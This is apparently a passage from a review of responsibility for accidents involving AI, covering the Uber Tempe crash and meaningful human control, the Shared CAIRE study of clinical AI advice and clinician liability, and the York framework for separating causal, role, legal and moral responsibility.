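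Some drivers got reminders when their supervision lapsed, and these kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some also got explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. The researchers concluded that these drivers had expected the car to handle it. In the researchers' account, an engaged driver has to understand that she needs to act, and her eyes and hands can't show whether she understands this.

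The 28% figure is an imperfect guide to real roads because the drivers were on a closed track, where they may have assumed that nothing dangerous would happen. It also combines results for two obstacles, one of them a bag that a driver might reasonably decide not to swerve for. But the finding doesn't depend on the exact percentage. After only half an hour of supervising, more than a quarter of the drivers failed at what amounted to braking for something they could see.

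This result is a problem for a company that relies on instructions. Telling drivers to stay attentive assumes that they lack motivation or knowledge. The drivers in the experiment knew the rule and obeyed the visible part of it, but each minute of faultless driving gave them more reason to believe that the car would cope. Lee and See would call this poor specificity, because the drivers' trust was justified for most of the drive but not at the one moment when the car could not cope.

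The experiment also complicates the case against Vasquez. Watching a television show was a more obvious failure than the Volvo drivers', and the experiment does not excuse it. But if a quarter of careful supervisors would also have hit an obstacle, a safety plan that depended on one supervisor was inadequate regardless of who that supervisor was.

Victor and colleagues conclude that automation should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that it only assists and that the driver has to lead. One way to do the second is to have the person drive and let the automation take over only when an eye-tracking camera detects distraction. De Winter, of Delft University of Technology, and colleagues tested such arrangements in a simulator study with 91 participants. A person who has to steer gets constant practice and has less reason to assume that the car will drive itself. The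 designers also chose not to announce the status of the backup, so that drivers would not come to rely on it. That may be sensible, but it means that drivers know less about what is controlling their car.

### Tracking and tracing

A person can sit in the driver's seat without being in control of the car. Philosophers at Delft, working with traffic engineers and psychologists, have developed the concept of meaningful human control to specify what else is needed. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking), and at least one person must understand the system and their own responsibility for it (tracing).

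Neither condition requires a person to steer, or even to watch, and a car with a driver could still fail both. A car with nobody at the wheel could meet them if its behaviour reliably reflected the right reasons and somebody suitable answered for it.

The most important human reason at Tempe was that a driver should not run over a pedestrian. Arizona law requires drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian on any roadway, even one crossing where she shouldn't. The software responded to that reason only under narrow conditions. Its prediction of whether a person would cross depended partly on where she was standing in relation to a crosswalk, and it discarded her earlier positions when it changed her label. On this reading, the car failed the tracking condition well before the final second.

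The braking pause is a harder case, because it did respond to a human reason: needless hard braking can be dangerous too. Apart from the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. The records don't show that sudden braking caused these crashes, but more false alarms are unlikely to have reduced them. Uber had good reasons both to avoid needless braking and to brake in emergencies, and it chose to favour smooth driving and leave emergencies to the operator. Tracking requires that balance to be acceptable given how unreliable a lone supervisor was known to be, and the NTSB's findings suggest that it wasn't.

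Uber later removed the pause, allowed the car to brake hard even if that would only soften a collision, and made the software remember an object's path when the object's classification changed. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. The engineers already knew which faults to fix, so the simulation shows that they corrected those faults, but it gives little evidence of how the car would respond to a pedestrian in an unfamiliar situation.

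For tracing, the question is who understood enough. The table summarises what the NTSB's findings imply about each party.

| Who | What they knew or could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Her duty to watch the road, the ban on phones, and that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks | Her own attention, and the car's movement at any moment |
| Engineers | That the car would not brake hard in some emergencies | The braking rules and the timing of the alert |
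| Managers | That some operators used phones, and that one person now did the work of two | Staffing, video checks and discipline |
| State officials | That companies were testing automated cars on public roads | What companies had to prove before testing |

No single row covers everything someone needed to know to see how dangerous the arrangement was. The engineers designed software that depended on an alert operator, while the managers made alertness less likely. A safety manager with the right experience might have put these facts together, but Uber didn't have one. Vasquez understood her own duty, but the whole crash could be traced to her only if she had also understood the system, and its most dangerous features came from other people's decisions. Uber later created a safety department independent of the engineers who develop the system, and this is probably the change that improves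 tracing most.

### Can anyone apply the conditions?

Some of what "responsive to relevant reasons" and "understands the system" require can be measured without settling the philosophical questions, though the phrases may seem too vague to test. Researchers can time how long a supervisor has between the first sign of a problem and the last moment when braking would help, and count how many people react in that time. They can ask operators to predict what the car will do in an unfamiliar situation, as the psychologists in the DARPA programme recommended for testing mental models. A company can count how often anyone reviews its recordings. At Uber, such checks would have exposed problems before the crash.

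Measurements alone can't settle how well an operator must understand a car, or whether one second of warning is enough when 90% of people react in time. Regulators would have to judge where to set these thresholds, as they do for other dangerous equipment. The Volvo experiment shows the risk of basing them on whatever is easiest to record. A company could meet a target for keeping drivers' eyes on the road even if those drivers would still hit an obstacle.

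A lawyer might instead worry that the tracing condition doesn't help assign blame. It could excuse everyone if interpreted strictly, because no single person at Uber understood both the software and the operators' working conditions. A looser interpretation implicates almost anybody who contributed to the tests, from a programmer to the governor, since they all had some understanding and some responsibility.

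Under the strict interpretation, a failed safety condition becomes an excuse. If nobody understood the whole arrangement, Uber should not have been running it on a public road, and whoever approved the tests without checking can be held responsible for that. Otherwise a company could protect itself by dividing knowledge among so many people that none of them knew enough to be responsible.

The loose interpretation is harder to dismiss, but shared blame need not be equal. It can depend on what each person knew, what they could change and how much effort the change would have taken. Vasquez could have put her phone away. Her managers could have watched a few recordings or kept the second operator, and the engineers could have set the alert to sound a second earlier. These are different failures, and admitting one doesn't reduce the others.

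The conditions for meaningful human control were devised to establish when people have enough control over a machine, so they cannot be used to decide who should be prosecuted. A prosecutor must prove that a particular defendant committed a particular offence. Researchers at York distinguish several senses of responsibility because answering for a crash, causing it and deserving punishment for it are separate matters. The concept of meaningful human control is more useful before a test begins, when a company can still change the software, hire a second operator or keep the car off the road.

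## Shared CAIRE: how the form of AI advice affects clinicians and their liability

When a hospital buys an AI system for its doctors, it decides how much the system will depend on one person's attention, much as Uber did with its test cars long before the crash in Tempe. The software could list a patient's risks, recommend a treatment, or agree a treatment with the patient and leave the doctor to approve it. In each case, the doctor will probably be held responsible for the result. Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation), a British research project, compared these arrangements in simulated consultations.

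The University of York and Bradford Teaching Hospitals, part of the National Health Service (NHS), ran the project. The white paper *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reported the results. Its title refers to the worry that clinicians will turn off AI they find burdensome or risky. Tom Lawton, an intensive care consultant, led the clinical and AI work, Zoe Porter led the ethics, and Ibrahim Habli led the safety science. Other members led on law, explainable AI and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use software. The team list includes no human-factors specialist, although human-computer interaction overlaps with that field.

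The whole team devised the forms of AI support. Specialist doctors helped write the cases and the AI's answers, and the human-computer interaction researchers built screens that looked like ordinary NHS patient records. Five patient representatives suggested what someone in each case might fear or ask. The last stage, in which other clinicians judged the consultations, was based on the English legal test for medical negligence. The white paper doesn't identify which features came from the ethicists or the safety researchers.

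### Six ways to run a consultation

The team compared an ordinary consultation with five that involved AI.

| Model | What the AI does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Traditional | Nothing | Talks with the patient and reaches a shared decision |
| 2. Prevalent | Recommends a treatment from the electronic record | Talks with the patient, then accepts or replaces the recommendation |
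| 3. No recommendation | Shows relevant information, such as the risks of each option | Talks with the patient and decides |
| 4. Recommendation with information | Shows the information and recommends a treatment | Talks with the patient and decides |
| 5. Conversational, for efficiency | Talks with the patient and agrees a decision | Signs off the decision, or rejects it and arranges a consultation |
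| 6. Conversational, for quality | Talks with the patient and passes on the conversation, with recommendations and context | Talks with the patient too, then decides |

For a patient with diabetes, Model 2 might just recommend starting insulin. Model 3 might predict the patient's blood test results or risk of a heart attack under each treatment, without recommending one. Comparing Models 3 and 4 could in principle isolate the effect of a recommendation, because both give the clinician information but only Model 4 adds a recommendation.

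Twenty-one clinicians took part, from specialty trainees with two years' experience to consultants. Each handled three cases from their own specialty, paired more or less at random with three of the six models, for a total of 63 consultations. Actors played the patients, except in Model 5, where the clinician read a conversation the AI had supposedly already had. The University of York's *Doctor Says No* reports that the researchers had written the AI's answers in advance, and that the clinicians learned only afterwards that the AI wasn't real.

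The diabetes doctors had to decide whether to prescribe insulin to a lorry driver, a pregnant woman and a patient with an irregular heartbeat. The obstetricians had to decide whether to advise a caesarean for a social media influencer, a woman whose earlier baby was premature and a woman with a traumatic previous birth. The AI's advice matched clinical guidance for the driver and the influencer, but contradicted it for the pregnant woman with diabetes and the mother of the premature baby. The cases of the patient with an irregular heartbeat and the woman with a traumatic previous birth had no clear answer, but the AI's advice oversimplified them by offering only one of the reasonable options.

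The researchers interviewed the clinicians after each case and again at the end, and surveyed the actors. There were 36 combinations of case and model, so each combination came up less than twice on average. That is enough to find out what kinds of problem arise, but not to measure how much their frequency differs between models.

### When the clinician and the AI disagreed

Disagreeing with the AI made some clinicians doubt themselves. One obstetrician saw the mother of the premature baby, who could not have a vaginal birth because of her vertical caesarean scar. The AI recommended one anyway and gave no reasons. The obstetrician kept wondering whether she was "barking up the wrong tree", and said that if the case went wrong, a panel of experts would say the output had thrown her and she would be to blame. Another obstetrician, who got the same recommendation with supporting information,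 disagreed and decided not to mention it to the patient. A diabetes doctor who disagreed with the AI about the pregnant woman felt they must be missing something.

Lawton and colleagues fear that such doubts will lead to "algorithmic deference", in which clinicians follow advice they consider second-best, perhaps to protect themselves from blame. This differs from automation bias as they describe it, because a clinician who defers this way may not trust the AI. But the white paper doesn't report how often anyone changed a decision because of the AI, so it is better evidence that clinicians face pressure to defer than that they actually do.

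The pressure wasn't always bad for patients either. In the lorry driver's case, the AI's advice was in line with clinical guidance. One doctor felt pushed to start the driver on insulin and would have been more comfortable continuing with changes to diet and exercise. Another disagreed with the advice and lost confidence. The white paper quotes both doctors to illustrate the dangers of disagreement, but a good second opinion should sometimes make a doctor uncomfortable. The study didn't measure whether doctors doubted themselves more when the AI was right than when it was wrong, which matters here as it does for trust.

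Clinicians generally preferred Model 3, which gave information without a recommendation. It saved them from looking up risks, and they could show the figures to the patient. They disliked recommendations that reduced a complicated choice to one answer or ignored what mattered to the patient, such as a mother's trauma from an earlier delivery.

This preference is plausible but the evidence for it is thin. The white paper doesn't report how many clinicians had it, and each clinician tried only half of the models. One who never saw Model 3 said they probably trusted the bare recommendation most, which was the version with the least information. Model 3 also caused some of the same problems as the others. The white paper links it to one of the unhappiest accounts of disagreement, from a doctor who felt "exposed" by the tool and guilty for perhaps not knowing enough. Another doctor felt like a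 "vessel" for passing on facts with both Model 3 and the conversational Model 6. Information can point so strongly to one treatment that a clinician reads it as a recommendation.

The conversational models did poorly. Every clinician who got Model 5 asked to see the patient instead of signing off the AI's decision, so it saved no consultations. Clinicians might become more willing to sign off as they got used to the system, but they would then also exercise less control over decisions they had to answer for. Some clinicians who got Model 6 complained of having to pick through a long conversation for the useful parts. One pointed out that if the AI had already told a patient the wrong treatment, the doctor would have to talk the patient out of it.

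### Who would be responsible

Every clinician expected to be liable if a patient was harmed. The only exception anyone suggested was a system that read the notes, talked to the patient and decided without involving the clinician. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) reports much the same from interviews at another NHS trust with 40 clinicians, administrators and AI developers who had worked with real systems. An Alan Turing Institute survey cited in the white paper found that only 30% of doctors clearly understood who was responsible for a mistaken decision made with AI. The two results may be compatible, since a doctor can be sure of being blamed without knowing how a court would divide the blame.

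The actors could blame the clinician, the patient or the AI, and under every model they blamed the clinician most often. The share who did so ranged from 60% to 91% across models, but each figure comes from only about ten consultations.

To explore the legal risk, the researchers asked 27 or 28 other clinicians (the white paper gives both numbers) to review transcripts. They drew on the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what they did. In 81 reviews, the clinicians agreed with the outcome 73% of the time and thought colleagues would agree 81% of the time. When asked who would be responsible for any harm, they named only the clinician in 45% of answers. Others said it depended on the harm, or named the hospital that had chosen to use AI.

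Under the Bolam test, a doctor needs the support of a responsible body of opinion, not of every colleague, so the reviewers' disagreement in about a quarter of cases doesn't mean that a quarter of the decisions were negligent. A larger problem is that the white paper doesn't break down agreement by model. Only 6% of the reviews, about five, concerned consultations without AI, so there was hardly any baseline. The review therefore can't show which form of AI advice leaves a clinician most exposed to liability, the question it was meant to help answer.

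### Seven recommendations

| Recommendation | Main evidence from the project |
|---|---|
| Give clinicians information, not treatment recommendations, until the law changes | Clinicians' preference for Model 3 and their discomfort with one-line answers |
| Reform product liability before letting AI tools make recommendations | Every clinician's expectation of being liable, and the team's analysis of UK law |
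| Make AI companies train clinicians and explain a tool's purpose, data and limits | Clinicians' questions about where the figures came from and how current they were |
| Don't treat AI as a senior colleague | Clinicians' self-doubt when they disagreed with it |
| Leave it to clinicians, with guidance, to decide when to tell patients about AI | Most actors didn't mind not knowing, and clinicians feared disrupting the consultation |
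| Design AI tools with their users | Clinicians' suggestions, such as adjusting risks for a patient's weight, and the team's experience of building the prototype |
| Give clinicians the right amount of information | Complaints about long conversations and about recommendations without reasons |

The advice on training and on the amount of information is well supported by the interviews, because the clinicians raised these needs themselves. Designing with users is sensible, but the project didn't compare its prototype with one designed without them. The call for legal reform depends on legal argument, since an experiment can show only what clinicians expect the law to do.

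The recommendation on telling patients is the most doubtful. In 41 of 53 consultations, the actors reported that the clinician hadn't mentioned AI, though this count includes some consultations in which no AI was used. Most didn't mind, but actors have nothing at stake in a consultation, and a few still wondered what else the doctor was withholding. Some said they would want to know when the decision was as important as how to give birth. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) includes informed consent among the preconditions for using clinical AI lawfully. The white paper itself notes that the UK data protection regulator expects disclosure if a clinician rubber-stamps an AI's decision, as a hurried doctor using Model 5 might.

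The Medical Protection Society Foundation funded the project, and the white paper thanks four people there for their comments. The foundation says it supports research that helps clinicians understand and reduce the risks they face. This legitimate aim gives it an interest in the conclusion that AI companies should bear more of the liability. Lawton also has a personal interest, and declared himself "a potential liability sink" in an earlier paper. The project studied only NHS clinicians, who work under UK law. According to the University of York's *Perceived 'burden' of AI greatest threat to uptake in healthcare, study shows* (2025), the team has written to regulators and the government minister, urging them to adopt the recommendations.

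### How a clinician becomes a liability sink

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) set out the legal argument in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, before the results appeared. They took the term "liability sink" from the heat sink, which draws heat away from the other parts of a machine. A clinician acting as a liability sink similarly draws liability away from the AI's makers and buyers.

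In Model 2, the AI makes a recommendation and the clinician accepts or replaces it. Developers have a reason to favour this arrangement, because software that supports a decision gets through regulation faster and more cheaply than software that makes a diagnosis. NHS guidance also requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision. In *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) complain that many companies develop the tool in isolation and then "bolt on" a clinician as a late safety measure.

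That clinician is badly placed to catch mistakes. A system that recommends diabetes treatments might be less accurate for some ethnic groups without the doctor knowing. The doctor has to either trust the system's recommendations or check each one from scratch, which repeats the work the system was supposed to save. Making a decision first and then comparing it with the AI's helps only when the two agree. If they differ, the doctor has to choose between them without knowing why they differ.

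A patient who is harmed has to decide whom to sue. A claim against the developer under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 faces several obstacles. The patient has to prove a defect in a system that few people understand. Software supplied without hardware doesn't seem to count as a product under the Act. Courts judge a product as it was when supplied, so they don't consider later updates. Producers can also argue that nobody could have found the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

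Suing over the clinician's negligence is easier and cheaper because it takes less evidence and the clinician is closer to the harm than the developer. The patient can also be fairly sure of getting the money, because the hospital is vicariously liable, meaning that it must pay for its employee's negligence. The clinician could then ask the developer to contribute, but would have to prove that the developer was liable, which brings back the same obstacles, and the developer's contract may exclude such claims. The liability therefore stays with the clinician, who had little say in how the system worked.

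The metaphor describes who is blamed better than who pays, because the hospital usually pays. But the hospital is vicariously liable only if the clinician is found to be at fault, and Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians involved in such incidents can suffer depression, anxiety and worse. Clinicians may cope better if they can learn from a mistake, which is difficult when nobody can explain what the AI did. They may also fear losing their registration, as one of the diabetes doctors did.

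The European Union revised its product liability rules in 2024 to address some of the problems of applying them to AI. The new rules don't apply in the UK, where the white paper also recommends reform. In the meantime, the paper suggests that hospitals avoid buying systems that make recommendations unless the contract protects clinicians who follow them. If a developer refused to include such a clause, that would be some evidence that it lacks confidence in the product.

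### Can a clinician safely follow the AI, or reject it?

The argument assumes that the patient can show the clinician was negligent. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, thinks this will often be hard if the clinician followed a tool endorsed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England. Such endorsement helps show that responsible doctors rely on the tool, as the Bolam test requires. Since the 1997 case Bolitho, the court must also find that the medical opinion is logical. A doctor who uses the tool on patients it wasn't designed for, or ignores its stated limits, loses much of this protection.

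Berz also argues that doctors are not negligent just because they reject advice from a system that is more accurate on average. The system may still be less accurate than a particular doctor, or less accurate for a particular kind of patient. In her view, a duty to follow the advice could arise only if the tool has regulatory approval and institutional endorsement, suits the patient, and gives output that the doctor can interpret. Even then, a doctor could depart from the advice for a good clinical reason, which they should record. Requiring interpretable output is reasonable in principle, but in the experiments on explainable AI, explanations often made wrong advice more persuasive.

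If Berz is right, the clinician is less exposed than the liability sink argument suggests, but the patient may be worse off. A patient harmed by an endorsed tool could fail to prove that the doctor was negligent, find the developer too difficult to sue, and get no compensation from either. Berz's partial remedy is that courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose information under its control. A developer or hospital would then gain less from the system's opacity.

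Courts have had few chances to test any of this. *Artificial Intelligence*, an undated note from the law firm Hill Dickinson, reports no relevant UK court decisions on liability for clinical AI. Stanford FSI's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care* explains that AI had rarely appeared in US legal decisions, so Michelle Mello and Neel Guha had to include conventional software in their review of more than 800 injury cases.

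A Brown University group that includes members of a laboratory for human factors in radiology has worked with a law professor and used mock jurors to study radiologists' liability. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, warned that missing an abnormality the AI had detected could be worse for the radiologist than missing it without AI.

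In a later study, 282 people acted as jurors in a hypothetical case where a patient suffered brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Medical Brief's *How AI is used affects legal liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of the jurors thought a radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, had failed in their duty. This fell to 53%, still a majority, when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the result. Reading the scan first may reduce radiologists' legal risk as well as guard against automation bias, but it takes more of their time.

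The same group had found earlier that jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI than if the radiologist had disagreed. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* adds that jurors were also more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates. These results support only half of the liability sink argument. Radiologists take more blame for wrongly rejecting the AI, but agreeing with it offers them some protection. A radiologist who wanted to avoid being sued would therefore follow the AI when in doubt, which is the algorithmic deference that the Shared CAIRE team feared. One of the researchers, Grayson Baird, points out that patients would then face unnecessary tests and anxiety.

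The experiments also cast doubt on the white paper's first recommendation. The AI in the brain scan case only flagged the scan as abnormal, without recommending a treatment, and jurors still held the flag against the radiologist. A doctor who ignores a high risk score in Model 3 could face the same question in court as one who rejects a recommendation in Model 2. Showing only information may therefore do little to protect clinicians legally, even if it helps them think.

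Mock jurors are an imperfect guide to British law, because English judges normally decide negligence claims without a jury. The volunteers also knew that the AI had been right, and they read a short summary rather than hearing witnesses from both sides. Fear of liability can influence doctors' behaviour even if courts turn out to be more lenient. Stanford HAI's *Liability Risk Healthcare AI* (2024) warns that this fear can make hospitals too cautious, and that failing to adopt a useful tool could come to seem harmful.

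### Lawsuits that don't involve the doctor

The debate about clinicians' liability may overlook most of the harm patients now complain about. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems for Healthcare Delivery* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) analysed 31 database entries on AI in American healthcare (12 legal cases and 19 reported harms). None involved a malpractice claim, or a doctor suing or being sued over a decision made with AI.

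In 11 of the 12 legal entries, an organisation other than the patient's doctor had used AI to make what amounted to a clinical decision. Some states had used algorithms to cut support for disabled people. Health insurers had refused to pay for elderly patients' care because software predicted a quick recovery, even when their doctors said they needed longer. Changing what the doctor saw on screen would not have helped these patients. Mansi and Riedl want explanations that patients and their lawyers can use to challenge such decisions, and rules that share liability among everyone who shapes those decisions.

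The collection is small, and the researchers don't claim it is complete. They kept duplicate entries from different databases, so the collection covers fewer than 31 separate events. The lack of malpractice claims is also weak evidence that doctors are safe from liability. Mansi and Riedl suggest that few doctors were using AI for clinical decisions yet, and that hospitals withdrew poor tools when doctors complained. Malpractice cases can also take years, and most settle out of court, where researchers can't see them.

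They also suggest that patients may not know AI played a part in their care. This is a further problem with leaving disclosure to the clinician, because a patient who doesn't know about the AI has no reason to ask whether its developer was at fault and is more likely to blame the doctor alone.

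## The York responsibility framework: mapping who answers for an AI accident

When a patient is harmed and the family says the doctor is responsible, they could mean that the doctor caused the harm, had the job of preventing it, owes them compensation or deserves blame. Any of these claims can be true while others are false. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for distinguishing these senses of responsibility when an AI system has contributed to an accident.

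Five of the eight researchers work in the University of York's computer science department, two in its law school and one in philosophy. Two of them, Zoe Porter and Ibrahim Habli, also led the ethics and the safety science in Shared CAIRE. The paper lists no human-factors specialist. The researchers took the senses of responsibility from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the conditions for liability from English-style common law, and they adapted their diagrams from safety engineering.

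### Who, for what, and in what sense

The framework analyses the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". An actor is an AI system, an individual person, or an institution such as a manufacturer or regulator. An occurrence is a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. The researchers mark an AI's decisions, actions and omissions with an asterisk so that readers of a diagram don't confuse a car's failure to brake with the driver's.

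They distinguish four senses of responsibility: causal, role, legal liability and moral. The table splits liability and moral responsibility in two, as they do.

| Sense | What it means | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The actor was a cause of the occurrence | The actor's contribution was a necessary element of a sufficient set |
| Role | The actor's position carries tasks, moral duties or legal duties | The role is fair if it is clear, suited to the context, achievable and free of conflict |
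| Civil liability (negligence) | The actor owes compensation | The actor owed a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused a harm that the duty covered |
| Criminal liability | The actor faces punishment | The actor committed the prohibited act with intention, recklessness or knowledge |
| Moral attributability | The occurrence was the actor's own doing | The actor caused it, could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the consequences |
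| Moral accountability | The actor deserves blame | The occurrence is attributable to the actor, who also fell short of a moral duty or standard |

The criminal conditions are simplified. Some offences have no mental element, and a high degree of negligence is enough for some kinds of manslaughter.

Accountability, in the broad sense of having to answer for an outcome, spans several rows. If an outcome is attributable to someone, others can reasonably ask that person for their reasons. Blame is appropriate only if the person also fell short of a standard.

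In the framework, an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but it can't have duties, be liable or deserve blame. Institutions can be responsible in every sense.

The senses of responsibility build on one another. A person must have helped to cause something to be morally responsible for it, and must have had a legal duty to be negligent, but neither condition is enough by itself. Safety investigators often avoid the word "cause", and NHS England advises them not to use it because people associate it with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues reply that investigators can trace causes without blaming anyone, as long as they remember that blame requires more than causation.

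The paper also lists causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability, which is too strict. A hospital can be vicariously liable without having contributed to the harm. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges this exception.

### A necessary element of a sufficient set

An everyday test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. Suppose two nurses, unaware of each other, each give a patient a fatal dose of the same drug by mistake. If either nurse had given nothing, the other's dose would still have killed the patient, so by this test neither nurse caused the death.

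Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory that avoids this result. Something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The first nurse's dose and the lack of an antidote were together enough to kill the patient, but the lack of an antidote would have been harmless without the dose. The first nurse's dose was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so was the second's.

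The test can mistake a side effect for a cause. If an overheating computer always switches on a warning light and then disables a car's brakes, the light comes on before every such brake failure but doesn't cause it. The researchers recognise this weakness and suggest also asking whether changing the supposed cause would have changed the outcome.

The test doesn't rank causes either. A supplier who delivered a faulty part years earlier can pass it as easily as a driver who braked late. For most accidents, the test produces a long list of causes, which the other conditions then narrow down.

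### When a role is fair

It is unfair to blame someone for failing in a role that nobody could have filled. Porter and colleagues therefore propose four criteria for judging roles:

- The role is stated as clearly as possible.
- It suits the context, with effort in proportion to the need.
- The person can achieve it with the abilities and support they have.
- It does not conflict with their other tasks or duties.

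A car company that expects a driver to take over instantly is giving the driver a role they can't fulfil. An engineer who has to meet a deadline with a product that isn't yet safe has conflicting duties.

The criteria also apply to the hospital cases. Duke's limit on alerts kept the Sepsis Watch nurse's role achievable, but the role was not fully clear, because nobody had told the nurses to read a patient's chart before phoning the doctor. In Shared CAIRE, signing off an AI's conversation with a patient was supposed to save the doctor time, but the doctor also had a duty to check the decision, which takes time.

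Human factors research can assess whether a role is achievable. Duke could have tested its limit by measuring how nurses performed at different alert rates. The York framework shows where such evidence is needed but includes no method for collecting it.

### One collision, several answers

In the paper's main example, which is fictitious, a cargo ship with no crew is sailing between two ports under the control of an operator on shore. The operator sees that it is on course to hit a crewed vessel, but the connection fails before they can send a command. The ship switches to autonomous operation, and its AI must now avoid the collision.

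The AI combines data from cameras, radar, lidar and echo-sounders. It is raining heavily, and salt covers the camera lenses because of poor maintenance. The engineers trained the AI to cope with poor images, but not with images this bad, and it fails to classify the other vessel in time. The other crew expect the ship to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions. Their tracking system shows its position, course and speed, but not what it will do next. By the time they realise it isn't going to turn, it is too late to get out of the way, and several of them die.

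The researchers first choose one outcome to explain, the deaths, and leave aside the fuel that also spilled into the sea. They trace the causes, then add roles, liability and moral responsibility in turn. The lost connection, the dirty lenses, the limits of the AI and the other crew's lack of time were together enough to cause the collision. If the lenses had been clean, the other factors might not have been enough, so the poor maintenance counts as a cause. The manufacturer's much earlier decision that the AI was safe to install also counts as one.

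| Actor | Part in the collision | Role | Liability for the deaths | Moral responsibility for the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Failed to classify the other vessel | A task only | None | None |
| Remote operator | Sent no command | Legal duty to help prevent a collision | Possible, if they breached the duty | None for the missing command, but some if they could have raised the alarm |
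| Communications provider | Let the connection fail | Legal duty to maintain the service | Possible | Possible |
| Ship's owner | Didn't keep the cameras clean | Legal duty to inspect and maintain them | Possible, including criminal liability | Likely, since the risk was foreseeable |
| Ship's manufacturer | Judged the AI safe to install | Legal duty as a producer | Yes, in the example | Depends on what it could have foreseen |

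The answers differ most clearly for the operator. The missing command was part of the chain of causes, and the operator had a duty to prevent a collision, but they couldn't have sent a command without a connection. The missing command is therefore not morally attributable to them. If they could have warned the other crew another way and didn't, they may deserve blame for that separate omission.

Legal liability can depend on what is easiest to prove. Porter and colleagues point out that tracing the AI's failure to a particular person or company may be extremely complicated, so the families might prefer to sue over the cameras. In the example, they win a claim against the manufacturer for negligence or a defective product. The owner could also face prosecution because the ship broke the collision rules. For that offence, prosecutors wouldn't have to prove what the owner knew or intended, but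 the owner could avoid conviction by showing they had taken all reasonable precautions.

The example is easier than most real accidents because the operator either had a connection or didn't. If the connection had come back for four seconds, whether the operator could have acted would depend on what the screen showed, how many other ships they were watching, and how quickly people react in that position. Two investigators could use the same diagram and disagree about the operator until somebody had studied those questions.

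### Too much blame and too little

The framework can expose two kinds of unfairness, which often occur together. Suppose the first news reports blame the operator for losing control of the ship. An investigator would check the operator's role against the four criteria, find that it became unachievable when the connection failed, and conclude that the reports put too much responsibility on one person. Porter and colleagues give the safety driver in the Tempe crash as a real example, though they accept that she was negligent.

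In the diagram, an asterisk marks the AI's own error, which means the investigator has to go on to the people who trained the AI, tested it and judged it safe. A manufacturer therefore can't end the inquiry by saying that the AI made the error by itself and nobody is to blame. For the same reason, Porter and colleagues reject any claim that a company has transferred its moral duties to a machine.

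The framework is less useful for dividing responsibility among several actors who share it. The researchers say that responsibility is often a matter of degree, and they mention philosophical work on measuring how much each cause contributed, but they don't choose a measure. An inquiry that finds both the owner and the manufacturer at fault would still have to decide how to divide the blame between them.

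### Machines that nobody controls

The manufacturer's excuse might sometimes be true. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could justly be held responsible. Normally, the user learns from a machine's instructions what it will do, and so takes over control of it from the maker. A person who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

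A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement, because neither side can predict what it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a child and injures him. The parents didn't choose the gallop, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it. Another example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer. An expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the program is meant for places without one.

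One reply is that the manufacturer could have foreseen the general danger. A company that lets a robot change how it moves can expect it to move faster at some point, and could limit its speed. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate matter and argues that there may have been no safer kind of machine to sell.

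The disagreement is largely about how much a person has to foresee. Learning machines will produce many responsibility gaps if the person must foresee the particular behaviour, but far fewer if foreseeing the kind of harm is enough. The York conditions require that the actor could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, without specifying how precisely. But for the ship's manufacturer, the researchers ask whether it could have foreseen that the AI's inability to recognise every obstacle might lead to a fatal collision. This broader test, foreseeing the kind of harm, seems better for life-critical AI because a company that knows its product will sometimes fail unpredictably can prepare for failure.

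Many medical AI systems don't learn after regulators approve them, so they don't fit Matthias's argument exactly, though they can still surprise their makers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that learning is only one source of the problem and that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps. The gap he described concerns culpability, or whether anyone can rightly be blamed. The others concern moral accountability, accountability to the public, and people's active responsibility for preventing harm.

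### Too many people to blame

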